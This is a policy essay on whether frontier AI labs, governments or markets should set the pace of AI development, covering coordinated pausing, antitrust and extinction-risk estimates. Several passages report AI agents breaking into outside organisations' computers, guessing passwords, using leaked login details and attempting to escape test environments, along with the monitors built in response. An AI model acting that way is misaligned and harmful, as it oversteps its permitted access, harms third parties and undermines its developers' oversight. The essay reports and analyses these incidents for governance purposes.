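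Among the chief executives, Sam Altman comes closest to this view, because he holds that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as writing that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have "significant costs", but that pacing will be worth those costs. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

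### Why companies would slow down together

Even a company that can slow down alone has a reason to want others to slow down too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. They believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. But testing takes time, and the first company to build a system may be able to lock in customers and hire scarce talent, so a company that is careful alone may lose the market to a less careful one.

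Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others hold back.
- They all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Frontier development does well on the second and fifth conditions, because no company would survive human extinction, but worse on the others. Trust between developers is low. Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it took AI's dangers too lightly, according to Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei notes in the essay that Parekh summarises, so a company that waits six weeks alone could lose much of its lead. Cheating may also give an unusually large advantage,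 because a developer that secretly used its newest model for research while its rivals waited would be improving the tool that produces the next improvement.

The 2019 paper suggests four ways to improve these conditions: correct false beliefs about the race, work together on shared research problems, open development to more oversight, and reward companies that meet safety standards. If Google wrongly believes that OpenAI is about to skip its safety tests, for example, Google has a reason to skip its own. An inspector whom both companies trust could remove that reason by correcting the mistake, without changing what either company wants.

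The paper also concedes that being first may matter less than people assume. Latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to rush and could be more cautious even without an agreement.

Developers have said they would slow down if others did. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 mainly because the danger depends on what all frontier developers do.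 The new version dropped the pledge to pause, and one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

An agreement that included those competitors would have removed Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own pause in September. It stopped work on its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors.

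### How a coordinated pause would work

Companies can cooperate on safety without touching the pace. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, sharing reports of incidents, and pooling computing power for safety research. He also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, and refers to Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal for a scheme of this kind based on evaluations. Such a scheme would work as follows:

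1. The developers agree in advance on tests for dangerous capabilities and on what counts as failing them.
2. Each developer runs the tests on its models during training and before release.
3. When a model fails, its developer stops the work that led to the failure and alerts the other developers.
4. The others pause similar work, even if their own models have not failed.
5. Researchers study the dangerous capability and build safeguards against it.
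6. Work resumes once the safeguards pass a test that the developers also agreed on in advance.

Suppose Google finds during training that a model can copy itself onto outside servers without help. Google stops the run and tells OpenAI and Anthropic, which pause their runs of similar size, so all three lose the same time. If the other two kept training, Google would fall behind for having tested carefully, and the company with the least thorough tests would gain. Even with this agreement, companies have a reason not to look for problems, since a company that finds nothing doesn't have to stop. Someone other than the developer should therefore run or check the tests.

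Versions of the scheme range from voluntary to legally required. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and public pressure pushes the rest to follow. The developers could instead sign a contract, or hire one auditor to test everyone's models and call the pauses, so that they wouldn't have to reveal secrets to one another. In the strictest version, a law requires both the tests and the pause. Someone can therefore support coordinated pausing without wanting to leave the decision to the companies.

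Coordination could also start as voluntary and become mandatory later. Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The body would start with voluntary reviews of models before release and could later make those reviews a condition of sale.

The first step is the hardest. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for shared measures of progress and for agreement on how much monitoring must improve before developers cross each threshold. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for such standards. OpenAI would mainly use *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text,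 and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word or word fragment equals that of a choice among ten equally likely options.

Amodei welcomed the idea, but perplexity has defects that Pachocki himself acknowledges. InfoCom, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement that comes from letting a model reason step by step. An agreement to pause at a certain perplexity could miss a model that had become far more capable by reasoning for longer. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The companies don't yet have a common measure on which to base a pause, though they may know more than anyone else about measuring AI.

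### The race to the top

Companies can influence one another without a formal agreement. Amodei describes a Race to the Top in which a careful company publishes safety techniques that rivals copy, adopts practices that attract staff the rivals also want, and publishes risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry. The best recent example is OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which Altman made within hours of Anthropic's.

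AI companies can adopt similar safeguards without copying each other. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. Both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so each had its own reason to build such a tool.

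Companies can also adopt a practice without fully carrying it out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the embedded evaluators do good work but lack the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also suspects that the signals Amodei relies on from recruits are unreliable. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they influenced the decision to join.

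This strategy is particularly hard to apply to pace. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic slowed down enough to fall behind, it would lose some of its power to make others slow down. He adds that a company in second place still has some influence, and the blogger replies that Anthropic therefore doesn't need to race for the lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait will be a good test of the strategy, because it slows the company down and does little to help it recruit. No other developer had adopted a similar wait by early December, but Anthropic had announced its own only days before.

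### How quickly the companies acted

Companies slowed some of their work at least four times between July and November 2026. The table compares how long each measure took with how long three AI laws took to come into force. The companies' times run from an incident, the company's disclosure of one, or its chief executive's call for a slowdown, and the laws' times run from the first formal proposal.

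| Measure | Clock starts | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | 21 July 2026, disclosure of the Hugging Face attack | By 18 August 2026 | At most 4 weeks |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training | 30 July 2026, disclosure of three break-ins by Claude | By 31 August 2026 | At most 5 weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September 2026, an agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | By 25 September 2026 | At most 5 days |
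| Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts a 14-day wait | 12 September 2026, Amodei calls for a slower pace | 30 November 2026 | 11 weeks |
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 40 months |

These figures understate how long legislation can take. California's 12 months becomes almost two years if counted from the introduction of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the act. Illinois followed California and New York with SB 315, which Amodei dates to early 2026. A law regulating the pace of development would probably meet more resistance than any of these.

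Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured in a skilled person's working time, doubles every four months, and the best model can do an eight-hour task when a legislator introduces a bill. If the law takes twelve months to come into force, that length will have doubled three times, to 64 hours, or eight working days. If it takes 22 months, as in New York, the length will have doubled five and a half times, to about nine weeks of work. The legislator would have written the law for much weaker models.

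The companies' measures look small by the same arithmetic. A six-week delay is about a third of one doubling, and a 14-day wait is about a ninth. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, although the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing or pausing parts of their work but neither was stopping.

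Besides waiting, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work. The November delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work, Parekh reports, including several of its most senior capability leads, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. During the 14-day wait, it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

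A small early delay can be better than a large late one if the danger arrives soon. If a developer finishes two new models a year and loses a full day of progress for every day it waits, Anthropic's measures would delay it by 70 days in the first year (the six weeks plus two 14-day waits). A law that required a 90-day wait but took effect after a year would not have delayed it at all by then. After two years, Anthropic's measures would have delayed it by 98 days and the law by 180. The company's measures therefore delay development more if the critical moment comes within about 18 months, and the law delays it more after that. A company can also start now and let the law take over later, so the fact that companies can act sooner is mainly a reason for them to act in the meantime.

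Companies also lose some of their speed advantage when they have to agree with one another. Every company measure in the table was one developer's own decision, and a decision by several rivals takes longer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in July 2023. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members twenty months later, in March 2025, and Felstead notes that few details of how the agreement works are public. Members were not asked to slow down, yet reaching the agreement took almost as long as New York spent on the RAISE Act.

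### Governments can be quick too

Statutes are slow to pass, but regulators can act quickly under existing ones. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In 2019, the American aviation regulator, on which Amodei wants to model an AI agency, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second fatal crash.

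The same is true of AI chips. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November, which restricts Chinese developers' remote access to chips, led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. Nvidia responded within weeks because Congress had given the department power over exports years earlier.

No American agency has a comparable power over the training of AI models. Congress could pass a short law now that lets an agency impose a waiting period and decide its length and the tests. The legislating, which is slow, would then be done before an emergency. This weakens the speed argument considerably, although it doesn't help while Congress is still debating or if officials refuse to use the power. President Trump has shown no wish to slow the industry, so for now a company's decision may be the only quick one available.

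### What the companies know

The second factual claim, that companies know best, draws on two older ideas that Amodei uses to explain his past caution about regulation. The first is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single person holds all the knowledge an economy needs. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. A central planner can't gather such facts before they go out of date. Prices convey this knowledge instead, because they change as people act on what they know.

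An engineer watching a training run may notice odd behaviour long before it appears in any report. She may know from experience that a certain test makes a model look safer than it is, or that a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it. A regulator writing detailed rules from a distance would miss much of this.

But Hayek was defending competition. If four companies met to fix a common pace for their industry, they would be doing a kind of central planning, with no price to judge their choice by. The problem he described also depended on knowledge being spread among millions of people. A handful of companies hold the relevant knowledge about frontier AI, mostly in written or digital records, which a government can demand.

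The second idea is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, they depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, cities could have easily restricted cars in 1900, but few people foresaw the harm cars would do.

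The dilemma applies to companies as much as to governments, since developers can't foresee all the effects of their models either. It favors rules that are easy to revise, which gives private agreements an advantage. If a test turns out to be useless, the companies can replace it at their next meeting. Amodei has warned that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when technology moves fast. Frazier agrees, and suggests that legislatures gather evidence on whether a law works and write sunset clauses, which end the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. His example of a poorly grounded rule is a proposal to make AI companions remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Users may learn to ignore the reminders.

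A sunset clause or a capable agency could give public law much of this flexibility. Some rigidity is useful anyway, because a company that can change its rule overnight can weaken it as well as improve it, and is most likely to want to weaken it when a rival is about to overtake it.

### What they failed to notice

Only the developers see how capable a model is before release, how much of their research it carries out, and how their safeguards perform in daily use. The incidents of 2026, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists with dates, suggest that developers do not always look at this information. Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had the records of what its agents were doing, but Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

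Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, guessing a password in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The public learned of the break-ins four months late, whether Google had overlooked them or kept quiet about them.

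In September, the AI evaluator Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website using tactics like those of OpenAI's agents, though it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. So in three of these cases, some of the information came from outsiders: a victim, a newspaper and an independent laboratory. A scheme that relied only on developers' reports to one another would have missed information that the developers had not noticed or did not want to share.

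The companies have since improved their monitoring, and such failures may become rarer. But the people with the best access to the facts can still overlook them, especially when they have hundreds of thousands of records to review and products to finish. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. That would be easier if companies promptly sent one another full reports of their accidents and near misses, the kind of incident sharing Felstead proposes.

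### What compulsory disclosure could change

Disclosure laws can narrow the gap in knowledge. In 2025, Amodei proposed using them to learn which risks were real, and then writing narrower laws against those risks. This was a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since it provided knowledge early without locking in the rules too soon.

Disclosure has limits, as the summer's events showed. A company can't report a break-in that it hasn't noticed. If it handed over everything, a regulator would need skilled staff, and probably AI tools of its own, to find the few dangerous runs among 141,000. Engineers also know things that disclosure forms don't cover. Embedded evaluators could learn some of this by working beside them, but only with access that the companies have so far been reluctant to give in full. A law requiring this access could also punish evaluators who leaked trade secrets,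 which would answer the companies' main objection.

The companies would still have better intuitions than a regulator about what the next model might do. Those intuitions are useful, and the regulator could ask for them, but they are uncertain and come from people with a large financial interest in the answer.

Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. OpenAI did act in September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, to its own disadvantage, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pledge in February on the grounds that other developers would not stop. It hadn't learned that its models were safer than it had thought, and better information about them would not have changed its reason.

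An agreement among the companies might make them more willing to act, because each would lose less by stopping, but it would not make them count harms that fall on other people. Suppose every developer knew that another month of testing would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. They would still have to decide whether the month was worth the lost revenue and the delay to new medicines, and no test result can settle that. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to give them a large part in designing the tests and a duty to raise the alarm, but it does not make them especially competent to decide how much danger other people should accept. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in its own proposal, which, according to InfoCom, holds that society must decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence.

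## The case for leaving the pace to competition

Some of the most powerful people in the debate think nobody should set a common pace, whether by law or by agreement. Each developer would move as fast as it thought safe, and customers, courts and rivals would punish it for misjudging this. Developers don't have to follow a common pace today, so supporters mostly want things to stay as they are.

Advocates of leaving the pace to competition make three separate claims: that extinction-level risk is too speculative to act on, that delay would mean giving up too much, and that anyone with the power to set the pace would abuse it. These claims need separate answers because someone can accept one without accepting the others. For example, a person who fears AI can still distrust every available regulator.

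### Who holds this view

In a post on 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have a strong commercial reason to make models that do what users ask, because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also thinks companies face "significant liability" for harm and can each slow down when they need to. His example was Meta's AI agent Muse, which the company held back for several months over safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same.

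Zuckerberg has some concern for safety, and even for pace. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he supports independent evaluators and says Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He thinks other companies can do likewise, and he wants the industry to rely on unilateral commitments of this kind.

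Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference the same day that companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang has a large financial interest in rapid development, though that doesn't make him wrong.

President Trump goes further, calling the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Huang and saying that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also argues that America would lose its lead over China if it slowed down, and that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* quotes him. Vice President JD Vance was more measured and said that the risks need consideration. In June,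 Trump had signed an order that let companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

The administration has since asked companies for more internal control but has not asked them to slow down. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the White House Accord's signatories have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that the independent committee overseeing the checks should meet by 31 January 2027. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has the task of keeping America ahead.

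The market argument works well for faults that customers notice, because a company whose agent deletes the wrong files will lose business. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that had no customers, and Hugging Face had not chosen to deal with those agents. An agent can also be perfectly aligned with a user who wants to hack a hospital.

Customers can miss even a fatal defect. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Airlines badly wanted a safe aircraft, and Boeing had a strong long-term interest in selling them one.

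### Incumbents, newcomers and open models

Many opponents of a slowdown suspect the motives of the companies asking for it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies could afford costly rules that would drive new ones out of business. It also argues that the race forces OpenAI and others to spend more than they earn, and that a common slowdown would let them cut spending without fear of a more aggressive competitor. An agreement with China could also restrain cheap open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Evaluators with access to every company's books would let the companies check that no member of the cartel was cheating, as published rates once did for railway cartels.

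Trump and his former adviser David Sacks offer almost opposite versions of this suspicion. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, who accuses them of regulatory capture, thinks regulation would protect them from newcomers. He also suspects that they want to avoid lawsuits, which could be expensive if one of their products carried out a damaging cyberattack.

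Whether a pace rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of a newcomer, and a law imposes a 90-day wait after any model that advances the frontier. Only the leader has to wait, because the newcomer's models don't advance the frontier. The newcomer could cut the gap to about three months.

Compulsory audits favor large companies over start-ups. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up trying to reach the frontier might have to pay before it had any revenue. A legislature could avoid much of this disparity by charging for audits in proportion to revenue.

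Companies would also save money by spending more slowly, but a rule that makes them richer can still protect the public. The American Conservative compares the supporters of pacing to "bootleggers and Baptists", the smugglers and preachers who both wanted alcohol banned. The smugglers stood to profit from a ban, but that was not evidence against the preachers' argument.

The charge is most persuasive for open models. Their developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release, so a demanding safety test might effectively ban the most capable ones. That would harm safety as well as competition. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face needed an open model, GLM, to analyse the attack on its systems because Claude's safeguards stopped it from answering questions about hacking. A model that answers such questions would also help attackers, so a legislature would have to weigh defensive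 uses against offensive ones for each dangerous ability.

### How speculative the risk is

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction are not scientific unless somebody can prove or disprove them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also quotes Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a second doctorate in microbiology, on whether an AI could make a virus to kill everyone. He compares the task to building with Legos without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the result.

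Xing's objection makes one route to extinction less likely, but leaves others. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test the prediction of extinction itself. But researchers can test whether models take the steps that lead there, such as escaping confinement, deceiving their overseers or improving their successors, and in 2026 they saw some of these happen. Such tests don't produce a probability of extinction, so people who want a number have turned to surveys.

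The most useful survey comes from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. For its latest round, it emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

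The researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered the same question with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these earlier figures with the question's exact wording.

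The spread of estimates matters more than the median. A quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, including some who gave 100 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania concludes that outsiders can usually rely on an expert consensus but that this field "can't agree on anything".

The figures have other weaknesses:

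- The question has no deadline, so 10 percent might refer to this decade or to the next thousand years.
- It combines extinction with a loss of human power that might kill nobody.
- Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest, or less.
- Staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less.
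- The answers predate the break-ins of 2026.

Wording can also change the answers greatly. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. If the answers to two such similar questions can differ by 56 years, the researchers' estimates of extinction risk should have wide error bars.

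Other estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century near 3 percent, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, put it at about 0.4 percent. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers 10 percent in a decade reasonable but says "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

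Some widely quoted figures are even less informative about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, but the paper counted a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Those models were trained on human writing, so their agreement with human researchers is not independent evidence.

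The estimates show that the fear is common among people who build and study AI, so anyone who says the risk is practically zero needs an argument that most of these researchers have missed. But the survey figures aren't reliable enough to use in a calculation, and they don't show whether a slowdown would help. In the previous AI Impacts survey, reported by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though they broadly agreed that safety research deserved more priority. In a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40 percent favoured slowing the most advanced systems, and almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

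### What a year of delay would cost

Slowing AI down could kill people, because some will die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. A simple calculation, with invented inputs, shows how large a benefit would justify this. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and a year's delay forgoes 6 million lives that AI would have saved, about a tenth of all the deaths in a year. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

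6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

If a year of extra safety work cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, it would save more lives on average than would be lost to the delay. If AI could have prevented all 60 million or so deaths in that year, the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. The table shows what share of the original risk a year's delay must remove in each case.

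| Risk of extinction without delay | If delay forgoes 6 million lives | If delay forgoes 60 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 19% of the risk | Cannot break even |
| 1% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 3% |

Other assumptions can lower the threshold. Many of the people new medicines save would be old. If each person saved gained ten years of life, while the average person would lose forty in an extinction, the threshold would fall to a quarter of its original value, or about 0.019 percentage points. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and counting 80 billion of them would divide the original threshold by eleven.

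The figure of 6 million may also be too high, because medical research would continue during a slowdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei, speaking at the same conference as Huang, said companies currently get perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value. Researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs, and the drugs would still need years of clinical trials.

On these figures, delay looks worthwhile even at fairly low levels of risk, provided it makes AI safer. Even Amodei accepts that some delays, such as a pause in 2023, would have been nearly worthless. If companies spent the year on new products, or if the important problems only appear in more capable models, the delay would lead to 6 million deaths without making AI safer, however large the risk. This is a stronger argument against a slowdown than the claim that extinction is impossible.

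### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for economic growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it before stopping it for good.

Each further year makes people richer, but it also endangers a life that has become more valuable because they are richer. Society should stop once

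value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk of extinction.

With Jones's numbers, the right-hand side is 10. He assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, so starting is worth the risk. When to stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing, society runs AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is about one in three. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists think, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and about a 4 percent chance that everyone dies.

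The results of Jones's model vary widely with the estimate of risk. The middle half of the researchers' estimates in the AI Impacts figures runs from 1 to 25 percent, with a median of 10 percent. If these figures applied to a single decade, which the researchers didn't say, the median would be close to the 1 percent a year that Jones assumes. At 25 percent, the annual risk would be nearly 3 percent, and the model would imply an immediate ban. At 1 percent, even the more cautious version of the model would imply about 27 years of rapid AI progress.

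Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks from AI if it reduces mortality as well as raising incomes. Someone who already has plenty gains little from another doubling of income, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. This finding supports the defenders of speed, provided that they rely on medicine and not on growth alone.

Unlike the break-even calculation, his model offers only a choice between using AI and stopping it, with no option to wait while researchers make it safer. In a 2025 paper, Jones considered spending money to reduce the risk. He noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and argued that AI could justify a comparable effort even if people cared nothing about future generations. By that reasoning, a society should also accept the economic cost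 of some delay, if delay reduces the risk as effectively as other spending.

### Who could be trusted with the power

The third claim would hold even if the risk were large and delay did little harm. A body that can decide how fast AI advances can also favour its friends, punish its critics and keep the best systems for itself. Mathur reports that Zuckerberg argued in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that the power of advanced AI should not belong to a handful of companies, institutions or governments.

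Officials can restrict AI models even without a law on the pace of development. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. According to The Straits Times, it had to use export-control law because no law on AI safety existed. The ban may have been sensible, but a statute that listed the permitted grounds for a ban and let a court review them would leave less to an official's discretion.

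Competition doesn't reliably spread power either. It does so where many companies can survive, but if self-improving AI gives the leader an ever-growing advantage, a race could leave one company with more power than any regulator. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies that the race will have a winner.

Forecasters also worry about concentrated power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimate a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the centralisation of power was one of only five risks that experts still thought more than 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe after practical countermeasures. This concern is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers, but it does little to justify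 preferring an unrestricted race.

### Acting when experts disagree

Disagreement among experts about the risk weakens the case for coercion. A law that makes companies wait restricts people who think the risk is tiny, and it delays treatment for patients who may not believe in the danger. Governments should have better grounds for this than one side's guess, and people can reasonably disagree with an estimate somewhere between 1 and 25 percent.

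But a company that goes ahead is also acting on a guess, and it makes that guess for everybody, including people who never agreed to the risk. Competition tends to favour the most optimistic guess. Suppose five developers each set their pace by the risk estimate of one researcher drawn at random from the AI Impacts survey. There is a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) that at least one of them would draw an estimate of 1 percent or less. That developer would race ahead, even if the other four had drawn 25 percent. Real developers don't choose this way, but the boldest of them can still put everyone at risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

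One common response to such uncertainty is the *precautionary principle*. Governments adopted its best-known version, which covers environmental harm, in the 1992 Rio Declaration. That version holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. On this view, developers would have to show that going faster is safe, even if nobody had proved that it is deadly.

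The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks too. Delaying AI could lead to more deaths from disease. It could also leave humanity less prepared for an engineered pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. Some of these harms are as irreversible as the ones the delay is meant to prevent.

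In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could end unacceptably, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions. The third might hold for a healthy thirty-year-old, who would probably still be alive to benefit from a cure that arrived two years late, but it would not hold for someone with a year to live, because an earlier cure could save her life.

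Any delay would harm some people, but a short wait would do less harm and be easier to reverse than an indefinite ban. If delay forgoes 6 million lives a year, a single 90-day wait would forgo about 1.5 million. It would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.018 percentage points. The government could end the experiment if researchers learned nothing useful from the first wait, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control.

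## Antitrust law and agreements supervised by government

An AI developer can slow down on its own without breaking American antitrust law, but agreeing with a rival that both will slow down may be illegal, even if they only want to prevent a catastrophe. Zuckerberg and Huang want each company to decide for itself, and a slowdown decided that way is the only kind that is clearly legal. Anyone who thinks separate decisions aren't enough needs a lawful way for competitors to slow down together.

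### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the act only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A violation can be a felony, punishable by up to $100 million in fines for a company and ten years in prison for an executive, although the Justice Department normally prosecutes only blatant cartels. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

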